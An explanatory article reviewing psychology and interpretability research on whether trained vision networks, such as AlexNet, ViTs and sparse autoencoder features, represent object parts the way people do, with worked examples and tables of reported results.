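# Do trained vision networks divide objects into the same parts as people do?

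## How people divide objects into parts, and what it would mean for a network to do the same

A vision network is a program that learns to process images from a large collection of examples. Its designers choose its general structure, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs, so nobody writes down what a horse looks like. Most people, if asked to describe a horse, would mention a head, a torso, four legs and a tail. Each of these is a part, which is a region of an object that people treat as a unit and can usually name.

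Experiments can test whether trained networks contain anything that corresponds to such parts. Psychologists care about the answer because it bears on how far networks can serve as models of human vision. It also matters for controlling AI systems, because people have to use distinctions they can draw themselves when they state a goal for a system or check which goal it pursues. The set of things and distinctions that a person or a model uses to represent the world is its ontology. Object parts are one of the few cases where researchers can compare a human ontology with a learned one and measure how well they match.

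Saying that a network divides a horse in a photograph into parts as people do could mean four things. It could mean that the network detects the parts, so that something inside it becomes active where the horse's head is and not elsewhere. It could mean that the network divides the horse at the same boundaries, with the head ending where people see the neck begin. It could mean that the network represents the whole horse through its parts and their arrangement, with the head in front of the torso and the legs beneath. Or it could mean that the network's output depends on the parts, and would change if the head or the legs did.

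A network can pass any one of these tests and fail another. It may detect horse heads very well but still identify horses by the texture of the coat or by the grass. Its detector may respond to the head plus half the neck, so that it finds every head but puts the boundary where no person would. A network might also use heads, torsos and legs but ignore their arrangement, so that it would still output "horse" if someone pasted the legs above the back. Or it might separate the legs from the belly at exactly the right line, because the light changes there, but contain nothing that links this horse's legs to those of the next. People can also be better at detecting parts than at judging how they fit together. In experiments that Petters, Hummel and colleagues describe and try to simulate in *How different are the visual representations used for object recognition*, children of seven to ten notice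 a swapped part almost as well as adults but do clearly worse when only the relative sizes of the parts change.

### Where one part ends and the next begins

The best-known account of how people find part boundaries comes from Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*. When two solid bodies interpenetrate at random, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, like the one where a candle enters a cake. A crease on an object is therefore good evidence of a join between two simpler shapes, even if they never existed separately, as with a nose and a face. Most real surfaces are smooth, so the crease widens into a valley. The minima rule is the hypothesis that people divide shapes where the surface or outline is most sharply concave.

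For an outline, the rule can be stated exactly. If θ is the direction of travel and s the distance covered when moving counterclockwise along the outline, with the object on the left, then the curvature is κ = dθ/ds. It is positive where the outline bulges and negative where it dents. The part boundaries are the points where κ is negative and has a local minimum. For example, the curve r = 1 + a cos 2φ, in polar coordinates, is an oval when a = 0.1. Its curvature is positive everywhere, so the rule gives no boundary. When a = 0.4, the curve is a peanut. At the middle of each side of the waist, κ equals (1 − 5a)/(1 − a)², or about −2.8. These are the only two negative minima on the curve, so the rule divides the peanut at the waist into two lobes. On the outline of a horse, the rule marks, among other places, the notch where the jaw meets the throat and the corner between foreleg and belly.

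The rule predicts that part boundaries will move when a viewer switches which side of a line counts as the object, because every κ changes sign. This happens in the drawing that shows either a goblet or two faces in profile. The line divides into forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin when seen as a face, and at different points into base, stem, bowl and rim when seen as a goblet. In the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit, the object stays on the same side of the line, so the rabbit's ear becomes the duck's bill without any boundary moving. A network could therefore find the right boundaries but misidentify the parts, or the reverse.

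The minima rule does not fully determine how an object divides into parts. It gives points on an outline but not how to join them into cuts. Hoffman and Richards give the example of an elbow-shaped block, which has a single concave crease and three plausible cuts from it. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman later proposed that, other things being equal, people choose the shortest cut. The parts also depend on scale, since a face has a nose and the nose may have a wart. Candidate parts differ in how strongly viewers see them as parts. In *Salience of visual parts*, Hoffman and Singh (1997) tie this to the part's size relative to the object, how far it sticks out and how strong its boundary is. After reviewing the experiments, Singh and Hoffman (2001) concluded in *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition* that people compute parts rapidly and early in vision,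 before they have worked out much else about an object.

People have a strong tendency to divide objects at concave parts of the outline, though there are many exceptions. De Winter and Wagemans (2006), in *Segmentation of object outlines into parts*, asked 201 psychology students to divide outlines taken from drawings of everyday objects. Each student received 22 outlines from a pool of 88. A fifth of the data was unusable, which left 10,773 cuts. Of the points where a cut met the outline, 74.3% lay on a concave stretch. Negative minima, the points where a concave stretch bends most sharply, made up only 23% of the special points of curvature on these outlines (maxima, minima and inflections), but they were the nearest special point for about 55% of the cut ends. Some of the exceptions arise because a cut has two ends. One end often lies on a concave stretch, while the position of the other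 depended more on distance, symmetry and the continuation of nearby contours.

Knowledge of the object also affected how the students cut the outlines. Half of the outlines were easy to recognise and half were hard, in pairs matched for the number of inflections. The easy ones received 56.5% of all cuts, and the students agreed more on where to make them. Someone who recognises a shape as a horse cuts it in places where someone unfamiliar with horses would not. A purely geometric rule cannot capture this, so the human standard for a network depends on learned knowledge as well as shape.

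A more recent experiment used shaded surfaces instead of outlines. In *Qualitative shape from shading*, Norman and Todd (2025) showed six observers, one of them an author, computer-made images of a rounded disk with a single bump in the middle. On each trial, a dot appeared on a line running out from the centre of the bump, and the observer used the keyboard to move it to where the bump ended and the rest of the object began. Each of the three lighting conditions had eight such lines. Nobody told the observers what should count as the edge. Their settings had an average standard error of 2.0 pixels in an image 1,200 pixels wide, which for six people means that individual settings varied by roughly 5 pixels. The average setting was 3.1 pixels from the nearest line of sharpest concavity, and changing the lighting barely moved it.

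The design also tested the minima rule against a proposal by other theorists, who had placed the edge of a bump slightly higher up the slope, at the line where the surface turns from convex to saddle-shaped. One observer, who was also an author, found it hard to mark that line when he tried, and his settings missed it by 16.3 pixels on average. For this one shape, then, the minima rule predicts human judgment almost perfectly.

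A lone bump on a smooth disk is about the easiest case, though. In a second experiment, seven observers traced the ridges and valleys of three irregular objects, including a bell pepper. Tracings by different people correlated at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.73 for tracings by the same person in two sessions. Ridges and valleys are not parts, but the results show that agreement falls quickly once a surface has more than one feature to mark. De Winter and Wagemans cite an earlier study of whole shapes in which agreement also varied. At least 11 of 14 subjects agreed on 81% of the part lines in meaningless silhouettes, but on only 60% in silhouettes of animals and a leaf.

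### What the pieces are, and what people call them

A boundary rule locates an object's parts without specifying their shapes. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) added a theory of those shapes. Biederman too assumed that vision divides an object at deep concavities. He proposed that it then matches each part to the closest of a small set of simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders, cones and wedges. A geon is the volume that a flat cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges (2 options) and full, mirror-only or no symmetry (3). Its size along the axis stays constant, grows, or grows and then shrinks (3), and the axis is straight or curved (2). Together these options give 36 geons.

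Biederman chose these attributes because a viewer can detect them in an image from almost any angle. A straight edge in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge in the world, because a curved edge looks straight only from rare viewpoints. He modeled his theory on speech, in which about 44 phonemes are enough to form every word in English. The arrangement of parts matters, as the order of phonemes does. A cylinder with an arc attached to its side is a cup, while one with the arc across the top is a pail, so a system must register how the parts are arranged to tell the two apart.

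Here a part is a type of shape that recurs across objects, so the cylinder in a cup is the same part as the cylinder in a table leg. This complicates the search for parts in a network. A unit that responds to the bodies of mugs may be responding to cylinders in general, and whether it then detects a part as people see it depends on which theory of human parts one holds. Hoffman and Richards objected to any fixed stock of shapes, arguing that no list covers faces, cars and shoes, and that one long enough to do so would look like a restaurant menu.

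How people describe everyday objects gives a third view of parts. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) reanalysed lists of attributes that people had written in 90 seconds for things such as chairs, guitars and saws, and separated the parts from the other attributes. Parts made up 64% of the attributes for categories at the level of "chair" or "table", compared with 20% for broader categories such as "furniture". Categories at the "chair" level also tended to differ from one another in their parts and share other attributes, while narrower categories, such as kitchen chair and living-room chair, mostly had the same parts and differed in other ways. Some of the attributes counted as parts are parts only in a loose sense, such as the wood of a guitar, and materials made up 9% of the total.

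According to the same paper, a part name such as "handle" or "seat" refers to both a look and a use. A handle is long, thin and sized to fit the hand, and it is used for grasping. An image shows the look, but it shows the use only indirectly, if at all. A network trained on still photographs also cannot learn a handle's use by grasping it.

### Where people differ

People, then, agree on many boundaries but less on which of them to use. Much of the difference is in how finely they divide an object. A driver may divide a car into a body and wheels, while a mechanic also picks out mirrors, headlights and screws. *LangHOPS* (Miao, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laptop, where someone who only wants to use it needs the lid as a part and someone repairing it needs the hinges.

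Use and shape can also suggest different part boundaries. The seat of a chair is a part because people sit on it, but on a moulded plastic chair it may curve into the back with no sharp concavity between them. In some postures, an elephant's outline doesn't show the concavity at the base of its trunk, but people who know what a trunk is will still divide the elephant there.

The term "human parts" still has meaning despite these differences, because people disagree mostly about how many cuts to make. One person may treat a cat's head as a single part while another separates the ears, eyes and nose, but the second division nests inside the first. Hoffman and Richards imagine a face divided instead into an eye-and-cheek piece, a nose-and-chin piece and a mouth-and-ear piece. This division cuts across the human ones at every scale, so making it finer or coarser would not make it match them.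 A network can therefore use finer or coarser parts than a given person and still divide objects as people do, but not if its regions straddle the boundaries between human parts.

### Three sets of part labels

Researchers score a network against images that annotators have already labelled, because they cannot ask a crowd of people about every image. Each collection of labels reflects one of the many ways to divide objects into parts. Three collections appear often in the literature.

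PASCAL-Part grew out of work on detecting animals. *Detect What You Can* (2014) supplied hand-drawn masks (a mask marks every pixel that belongs to a region) for the body parts of six kinds of animal, and tested a detector on heads, torsos and legs. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later provided a larger collection of photographs from ImageNet, the standard set of images sorted into 1,000 categories on which many networks train. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), better known as CUB, marks bird parts with points instead of regions. Five paid online workers clicked on each part, and the median of their clicks became the label.

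| Label set | Coverage | Form of a label | How it divides an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 categories, about 10,000 images | region | cat: small parts such as eye, ear and nose |
| PartImageNet | 158 categories, about 24,000 images | region | cat: head, body, foot, tail; bird: the same plus wing |
| CUB | 200 bird species, 11,788 images | point | bird: 15 points |

The entry for cats in PASCAL-Part follows a later revision, Pascal-Part-116, as Miao and colleagues describe it. They also note that an earlier segmentation model that had learned the fine labels did poorly when tested on PartImageNet, which includes the cat's eyes, ears and nose under the single label "head". A poor score of this kind is weak evidence about whether the model finds the parts of cats.

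Some of these choices were made for convenience. He and colleagues wanted one list of parts for all 46 of their four-legged animals, and since only some of the animals have horns, they counted horns as part of the head. Their list has no neck or leg. For cars, they label the body, tires and side mirrors, but not the doors or windows. CUB marks parts with points instead of boundaries, which suits a bird's belly because nothing like a crease separates it from the rest of the bird. But this means CUB can only show whether a network detects a part in roughly the right place, not whether it draws the boundary where people do.

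PartImageNet's annotators agreed on part boundaries partly because they coordinated. He and colleagues name the line between head and body as a case where no rule could keep all annotators consistent, so they gave each group of animals to one team, whose members could talk freely and settle on a practice. Inspectors then sent back work that deviated. Norman and Todd's observers agreed without any contact, so their agreement should carry more weight. When a network's boundary misses a PartImageNet mask by a few pixels at the neck, the network may only be departing from a convention that one team adopted.

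Datasets with part labels also cover few kinds of object. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), PartImageNet had part labels for more categories than any other earlier dataset, with 158 compared with 75 for PACO, another recent collection. Those 158 are under a sixth of the categories in ImageNet, and 118 of them are animals or other things that bend. Findings about "parts" in networks are therefore mostly about the parts of animals, with some vehicles.

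### What a network contains

An image reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which the network passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, which are adjusted during training. It adds the results in many different combinations and applies a simple non-linear step to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. Activations differ from image to image, so one has to examine them to find out whether the network divides the object in an image into parts.

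The basic unit of a convolutional network (CNN) is the filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer typically detect edges and spots of colour. Filters in later layers take the maps from earlier layers as input, so they can combine edges into corners and curves, and each value in their maps depends on a larger area of the image. In some later layer, a filter could come to respond to wheels or to heads.

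A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. In every layer, a step called attention then updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of information from all the patches, using weights computed anew for each image. The vector for a patch on a horse's knee can therefore include information about the horse's head at the other end of the image. This means that evidence that seems to come from a leg may have come from elsewhere.

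Patches also give only a coarse measure of where a boundary lies. In this example one patch covers a sixteenth of the image's width, whereas Norman and Todd's observers placed the edge of a bump to within about a four-hundredth. Comparing a transformer's boundaries with human ones therefore usually means checking which whole patches go together.

Researchers use the word "feature" for a filter, a neuron or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons) that responds to some property of the image. A part detector is a feature, or a small set of features, that is active where a given part appears and inactive elsewhere. Neither kind of network requires part detectors by design, so any that exist come from training. There are three common ways to train these networks.

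The oldest of the three training methods discussed here uses class labels. The network scores each category for a photograph, and training adjusts the weights so that the correct category scores higher next time. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Its training moves the vector for an image closer to the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is self-supervised, meaning that it learned without labels or captions. Its training rewards similar outputs for different crops of the same picture and correct predictions about hidden patches.

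None of the three supplies part masks. Captions may occasionally mention a tail or a wheel, but they don't give its location in the image. Each kind of training rewards whatever helps with its own task, and Tversky and Hemenway's results suggest that, for class labels, recognising parts helps with only some distinctions. Parts help to tell a dog from a fish or a bicycle, but they are of little help between kinds that share them, such as the breeds of dog that make up more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Detecting legs does not help a network tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, although the set of the ears, which is a property of a part, does. For many other pairs of breeds, the colour and texture of the coat would be enough.

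## Single filters and neurons that respond to parts

Early pictures of what convolutional filters respond to made it seem that part detectors arise on their own. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs labelled only by class. For each of a random selection of filters, they found the nine places in a separate set of photographs where the filter was most active, and traced that activity back through the layers to the pixels that caused it. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and filters in the third to textures such as mesh. In the fourth layer, one filter responded to the faces of dogs and another to the legs of birds.

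They also tested whether the network treats the same part alike in different images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the left eye in each, and recorded which values in a layer rose and which fell. If something in the layer corresponds to a left eye, the same values should move in the same direction for every dog. In the fifth layer, disagreement between the dogs scored 0.069 when the left eye was covered, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed patches. Two layers later, the difference had almost disappeared. Five dogs are weak evidence, and the test measures a whole layer, so it can't show that any one filter detects eyes.

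*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used human judgments to compare two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit (a single filter or neuron), paid online workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, named what the highlighted regions had in common and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. The network trained on objects had more units for object parts, most of them around the fourth layer, while the network trained on places had more units for whole objects. Zhou and colleagues also warned that although the eyes, nose and mouth of a face are parts with functions and names, the parts most useful for recognition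 might be different.

To measure how often the part appears without the filter responding, researchers have to test the filter on all the images, with labels for where the parts are, because the filter's strongest responses cannot show these cases.

### Scoring every filter as a part detector

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran such a test on AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, and the last has 256 filters. They used a version trained first on ImageNet's categories and then on detecting 20 kinds of object. They took their labels from PASCAL-Part, merged those such as "front left wheel" and "back left wheel", and dropped the smallest and rarest parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object.

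The method turns each filter into a detector. The filter produces a map of its activity over a photograph cropped to one object, and every local peak in the map becomes a detection, scored by the peak's height. The detection initially covers the whole region of the image that feeds into the peak. In the last layer this region is a square that takes in most of the object, which is much too large for an ear and the wrong shape for a leg. A regressor, here a linear formula fitted to the labelled parts, therefore moves and resizes the square into a tighter box. Each pairing of a filter with a part has its own regressor, which uses the position of the peak and the activations immediately around it. The reasoning is that a filter that always peaks at the same offset from a horse's leg carries information about the leg, even if the original square fits it poorly.

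The next step is to compare the detector's box with the labelled one. Their overlap, or intersection over union, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. If a horse's head fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right, they share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, so the overlap is 0.43. A shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a detection as correct at 0.4 or more. This standard is lenient about boundaries, since a box that contained the whole head and an equal area of neck would score 0.5 and pass. The study therefore measures whether filters detect parts, but gives little evidence of where they divide the object.

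Average precision then summarises all of a filter's detections in one number. Suppose the photographs contain four horse heads and a filter makes five detections. Ranked from highest score to lowest, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of detections so far that are right, so it is 1 at the first head, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The filter misses the fourth head, which counts as 0. The average over the four heads is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%. Missing heads and ranking other things above them both lower a filter's average precision.

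One filter may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the study also looked for good combinations of filters. A genetic algorithm started with 200 random selections of filters and scored each by the average precision of its pooled detections. It then recombined the better selections, with some random changes, and repeated this for 100 rounds. Pooling the best individual filters did not help, because they tended to find the same instances of a part while each added its own false detections.

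| Part | First layer, best combination | Fifth layer, best single filter | Fifth layer, best combination | Filters in the fifth-layer combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 49.6 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Horse leg | 6.5 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Horse head | 5.7 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 22 |
| Horse ear | 1.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
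| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.6 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

The scores in the table are average precision, in percent, from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues. They counted a part as present in the network if its best combination of filters in the fifth layer scored above 30%, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 met it. Horses' torsos and legs scored above 30%, and their heads scored just below.

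Most of the conditions favoured the network. The filters received only crops of the right kind of object, and the network had trained on the same photographs. Four of the 34 successes are sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which few people would call parts.

Even 34 may be too many, judging by the first-layer scores. First-layer filters detect edges and spots of colour, but some of them find horse torsos with an average precision of almost 50%. Without the regressor, they score zero on such parts. The torso usually fills the middle of a crop of a horse, so the regressor, which takes the position of the filter's peak as an input, can probably produce a good box whatever the filter responds to. For the largest parts, a score above 30% is therefore weak evidence that any filter represents the part. Better evidence comes from parts whose scores rise steeply from the first layer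 to the fifth, such as the heads of cats and people.

Under a more lenient criterion that ignored false detections, some combination of filters found more than half of the instances for 71 of the 105 parts. So for many parts, the network has filters that respond to most instances but also to many other things.

The parts that scored well were mostly large, and a part's relative size correlated with its score at 0.7. Wheels and people's heads scored well despite being fairly small. Both are useful for recognition, and across all parts the score also correlated (0.65) with how much the network's confidence in the object fell when the researchers blacked out the part. But size and usefulness correlated more strongly with each other (0.87), so the study cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

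### What most filters respond to

PASCAL-Part doesn't label many parts, such as the door handles of cars, so a test that relies on its labels would miss a filter that detected one of these. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore started from the filters and asked what each one responds to. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten crops with the strongest responses. If the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it. Two experts split the work. Both judged one of the kinds of object, and they gave the same type of answer for it 79% of the time.

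For a typical kind of object, only 7% of the filters, or about 18, responded to a part. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to some other consistent theme. This last group is the most informative about where networks divide objects. Its filters responded to colours and textures, but also to pieces of parts, groups of parts and regions that cross a boundary. One responded to the area between a dog's eyes and nose, another to the legs and beaks of birds, and another to the top of a train and the sky above it. The annotators saw no consistent theme in most of the remaining filters.

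The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not include. Some are pieces of a labelled part, such as parts of a bicycle wheel. For several animals, they named "belly" and "back" where PASCAL-Part has a single torso. These finer divisions fall within the labelled parts, so they still count as human parts.

Part filters are much more common among the filters that matter for recognition. To find these, the researchers set one filter's map to zero at a time and measured how far the network's score for the object fell. On average, nine filters per kind of object had a clear effect. Of these, 40% responded to a part, 30% to something else consistent and 4% to background, while the annotators could see no theme in 18%. So AlexNet seems to use parts to recognise objects, though many of its most important filters respond to other consistent things.

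This difference could help explain the earlier impression. Someone who studies the filters that contribute most to recognition will find that four in ten respond to parts, and could easily conclude that the same is true of the whole layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. This is not a good explanation for Zeiler and Fergus, who chose the filters for their pictures at random, although the examples they singled out in the text were dog faces and birds' legs.

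The choice of images probably mattered more. When annotators judged filters by their ten strongest responses to each kind of object, 59 of the 105 labelled parts seemed to emerge, compared with 34 when every image counted and the boxes had to fit the parts. A filter can therefore look like a wheel detector in the ten images where it responds most strongly, while missing many wheels and responding to plenty of other things.

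Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give an example, though with a whole object instead of a part. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one AlexNet unit, 59 (98%) showed monarch butterflies, so by the standard of the 2014 study it was a butterfly detector. But the test images included 1,241 of monarchs, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of these. At the lower threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, monarchs made up less than 1% of the images above it.

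That last figure looks worse than it is because monarchs were rare, making up fewer than two in every thousand images. Even a unit that stayed below the threshold for 99% of the other images would give about six false alarms for each monarch. The missed monarchs are the more serious problem, because rarity does not explain them.

### Network Dissection

Human judges are slow and newer networks have thousands of units, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the judging in *Network Dissection*. They combined several collections of labelled images into one called Broden, with labels for 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Many of the part labels come from PASCAL-Part.

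For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. In each image, it enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level. For each concept, it counts the pixels that these regions share with the concept's labelled masks across all the images, and divides by the number of pixels that either covers. This is the same overlap measure as before, but for masks of any shape and without a regressor. The method gives the unit the label with the highest overlap and counts it as a detector if that overlap is above 0.04.

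A threshold of 0.04 is very low. If a unit's active region has the same area as the part, the unit passes when just under 8% of that region lies on the part. The low threshold is partly justified because every unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, so even a perfect unit for something that fills 5% of the pixels could not score above 0.1. An overlap of 8% is also far above chance, since a part that fills 0.5% of the pixels would on average cover only 0.5% of a randomly placed region. A label from Network Dissection therefore shows that a unit favours a concept, but the unit may also respond to many other things.

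Later work on the same method found that a unit can be useful for detecting an object even if its overlap with that object is low. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit whose overlap with aeroplanes was only 9%, but which separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from everything else with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over aeroplanes and other images. By contrast, Gale and colleagues found that three units with the highest dissection scores for buses in their networks were more active for buses on average, but that many other images activated them just as strongly.

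*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) counts the units that respond to each kind of concept in an AlexNet trained on places, and few respond to parts. The counts include only units for which people had written a description that other people then accepted.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
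|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

The remaining units in each layer responded to materials or whole scenes. In the last layer, object units outnumbered part units by seven to one. Network Dissection's automatic labels were somewhat less reliable than the human ones. For the 16 part units in the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 88% of the human ones.

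VGG-16, a deeper network trained on places, had a larger share of parts. Bau and colleagues (2020) counted distinct concepts instead of units, and found that the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25. A separate segmentation network supplied the masks, so any errors it made about parts would affect the counts.

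The labels may also reduce the number of parts found. Broden merges the legs of all animals into one label, "leg". A unit that responded perfectly to horses' legs and to no other legs would overlap poorly with that label, because the label's masks also cover the legs of cats, cows and people. The unit could easily end up with the label "horse" instead.

### What the training task changes

What a network trains on affects how many parts it detects. In the comparison by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the mean score for parts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was 24.2% after training to detect objects, 23.2% after training on ImageNet's categories alone and 18.1% after training on places. Learning to locate objects as well as name them therefore made little difference, but the network trained only on places was clearly worse at detecting parts. This agrees with the human judgments from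 2014, where training on places produced more units for whole objects. A bed helps to identify a bedroom much more than its leg does.

The first self-supervised networks had few units for objects or parts. Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained on tasks such as reordering shuffled pieces of an image, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or adding colour to grey photographs. Most had many texture detectors. The networks trained on sound and on shuffled pieces had a few units for objects and parts, and recognising a person or a car might help with those tasks. These methods are about six years older than DINOv2, so their results are a poor guide to current self-supervised models.

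However, a network can develop units that match parts without training on labels. The 2020 study also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens and was trained on unlabeled photographs. One of its middle layers had 41 units that matched parts of objects and 19 that matched whole objects, the reverse of the pattern in the classifiers. This is probably because a generator has to draw every visible part of an oven, while a classifier can ignore any part that does not help it choose an answer.

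### Why one unit is a poor place to look

All of these studies examine units one at a time, which makes sense only if units are special in some way. A layer with 256 units represents each position in an image as a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. Bau and colleagues tested whether the axes matter by rotating the space at random. Rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next step gives the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to line concepts up with individual units.

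This shows that units are better than random directions, which is a modest standard. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared units with directions fitted to each concept in Broden. They learned a weight for every filter in a layer so that the weighted sum marked out the concept as well as possible. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted sum marked the concept's region at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts, and detected whether the concept was in the image at least as well for 88%. Most of the remaining concepts were very small or had few examples.

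About eight filters worked best for marking out parts, and about 16 for objects. The figure for parts is only a rough guide to how many filters are involved, because performance fell when more were available. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning weights for small regions. They also found that the best single filter for a concept often didn't overlap with it at all in a given image, because nothing in the filter's map reached the threshold. A search for the one filter that detects horse legs can therefore fail even when the layer as a whole contains the information.

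The opposite problem arises when one unit responds to several things. Sometimes these things are related. For example, Fong and Vedaldi found an AlexNet filter that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the word "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to many unrelated features. Its example, which Olah and colleagues described in 2017, is a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to the bodies of cars. When such a neuron is active, that alone doesn't show whether the image contains a face.

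It is not always clear whether a filter responds to several unrelated parts or to one property they share. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention a filter that responds to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. They suggest that it may respond to a single property that people don't notice. One candidate is the place where an object meets the ground. If that is right, the filter has one consistent meaning, but it groups things that people name separately. Annotators who saw only cars would label it a wheel detector.

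A network could represent two parts separately even if none of its units does. Let L be the strength of the evidence for a leg at some position and W the strength of the evidence for a wheel. Suppose one unit computes L + W and another computes L − W. Each depends on both parts, so neither is a good leg detector. But half the sum of the two units is exactly L and half their difference is exactly W, so together they give the evidence for each part separately.

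A layer may also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature interferes slightly with others. The interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, where it produced both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single clear meaning. The paper also notes that in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. This complicates the search for parts, because part detectors are also more common in the later layers.

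According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much superposition and the other possible causes each contribute to the mixing in a trained model, and polysemantic units also arise in small models with capacity to spare. Newer architectures also have mixed units. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examined the image encoder of a vision-language model, which processes pictures together with text, and found a neuron that responded to both squares and circles but hardly at all to a triangle. The neuron's activity was also poorly centred on the shapes, because attention had moved information between patches.

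Researchers have since broadened the term "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes the activity of a neuron or filter, a weighted sum of many neurons, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to separate what individual neurons mix together.

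## Features found by sparse autoencoders, matched with human labels

Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled examples of a concept to find its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels, by learning to rewrite each vector of a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In a vision transformer, each vector usually represents one image patch. Researchers can then look at the patches where each feature is active and check whether any features match human labels.

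A widely used version, the TopK SAE, has two steps. If x is a patch's vector of d numbers and the dictionary has f features, then

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc turns the shifted vector into f scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of feature activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is the offset plus the sum of k directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ over many patches.

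Suppose a network has only two neurons but represents three features, with the directions (1, 0) for a head, (−0.5, 0.87) for a leg and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wheel. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. A patch that shows a leg at strength 2 has the activations (−1, 1.73). The scores are −1 for the head, 2 for the leg and −1 for the wheel, so the SAE keeps only the leg and reconstructs the patch exactly. The first neuron's value is −1 for both this leg and an equally strong wheel, so the SAE's scores distinguish the two parts but that neuron's value doesn't.

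The limit on active features can also produce features that people wouldn't call parts. A patch showing a head and a leg, each at strength 2, has the activations (1, 1.73). With k = 1, the SAE has to drop one of the two. If such patches were common, the SAE could reconstruct them better by adding a fourth feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87), which would represent a head and a leg together.

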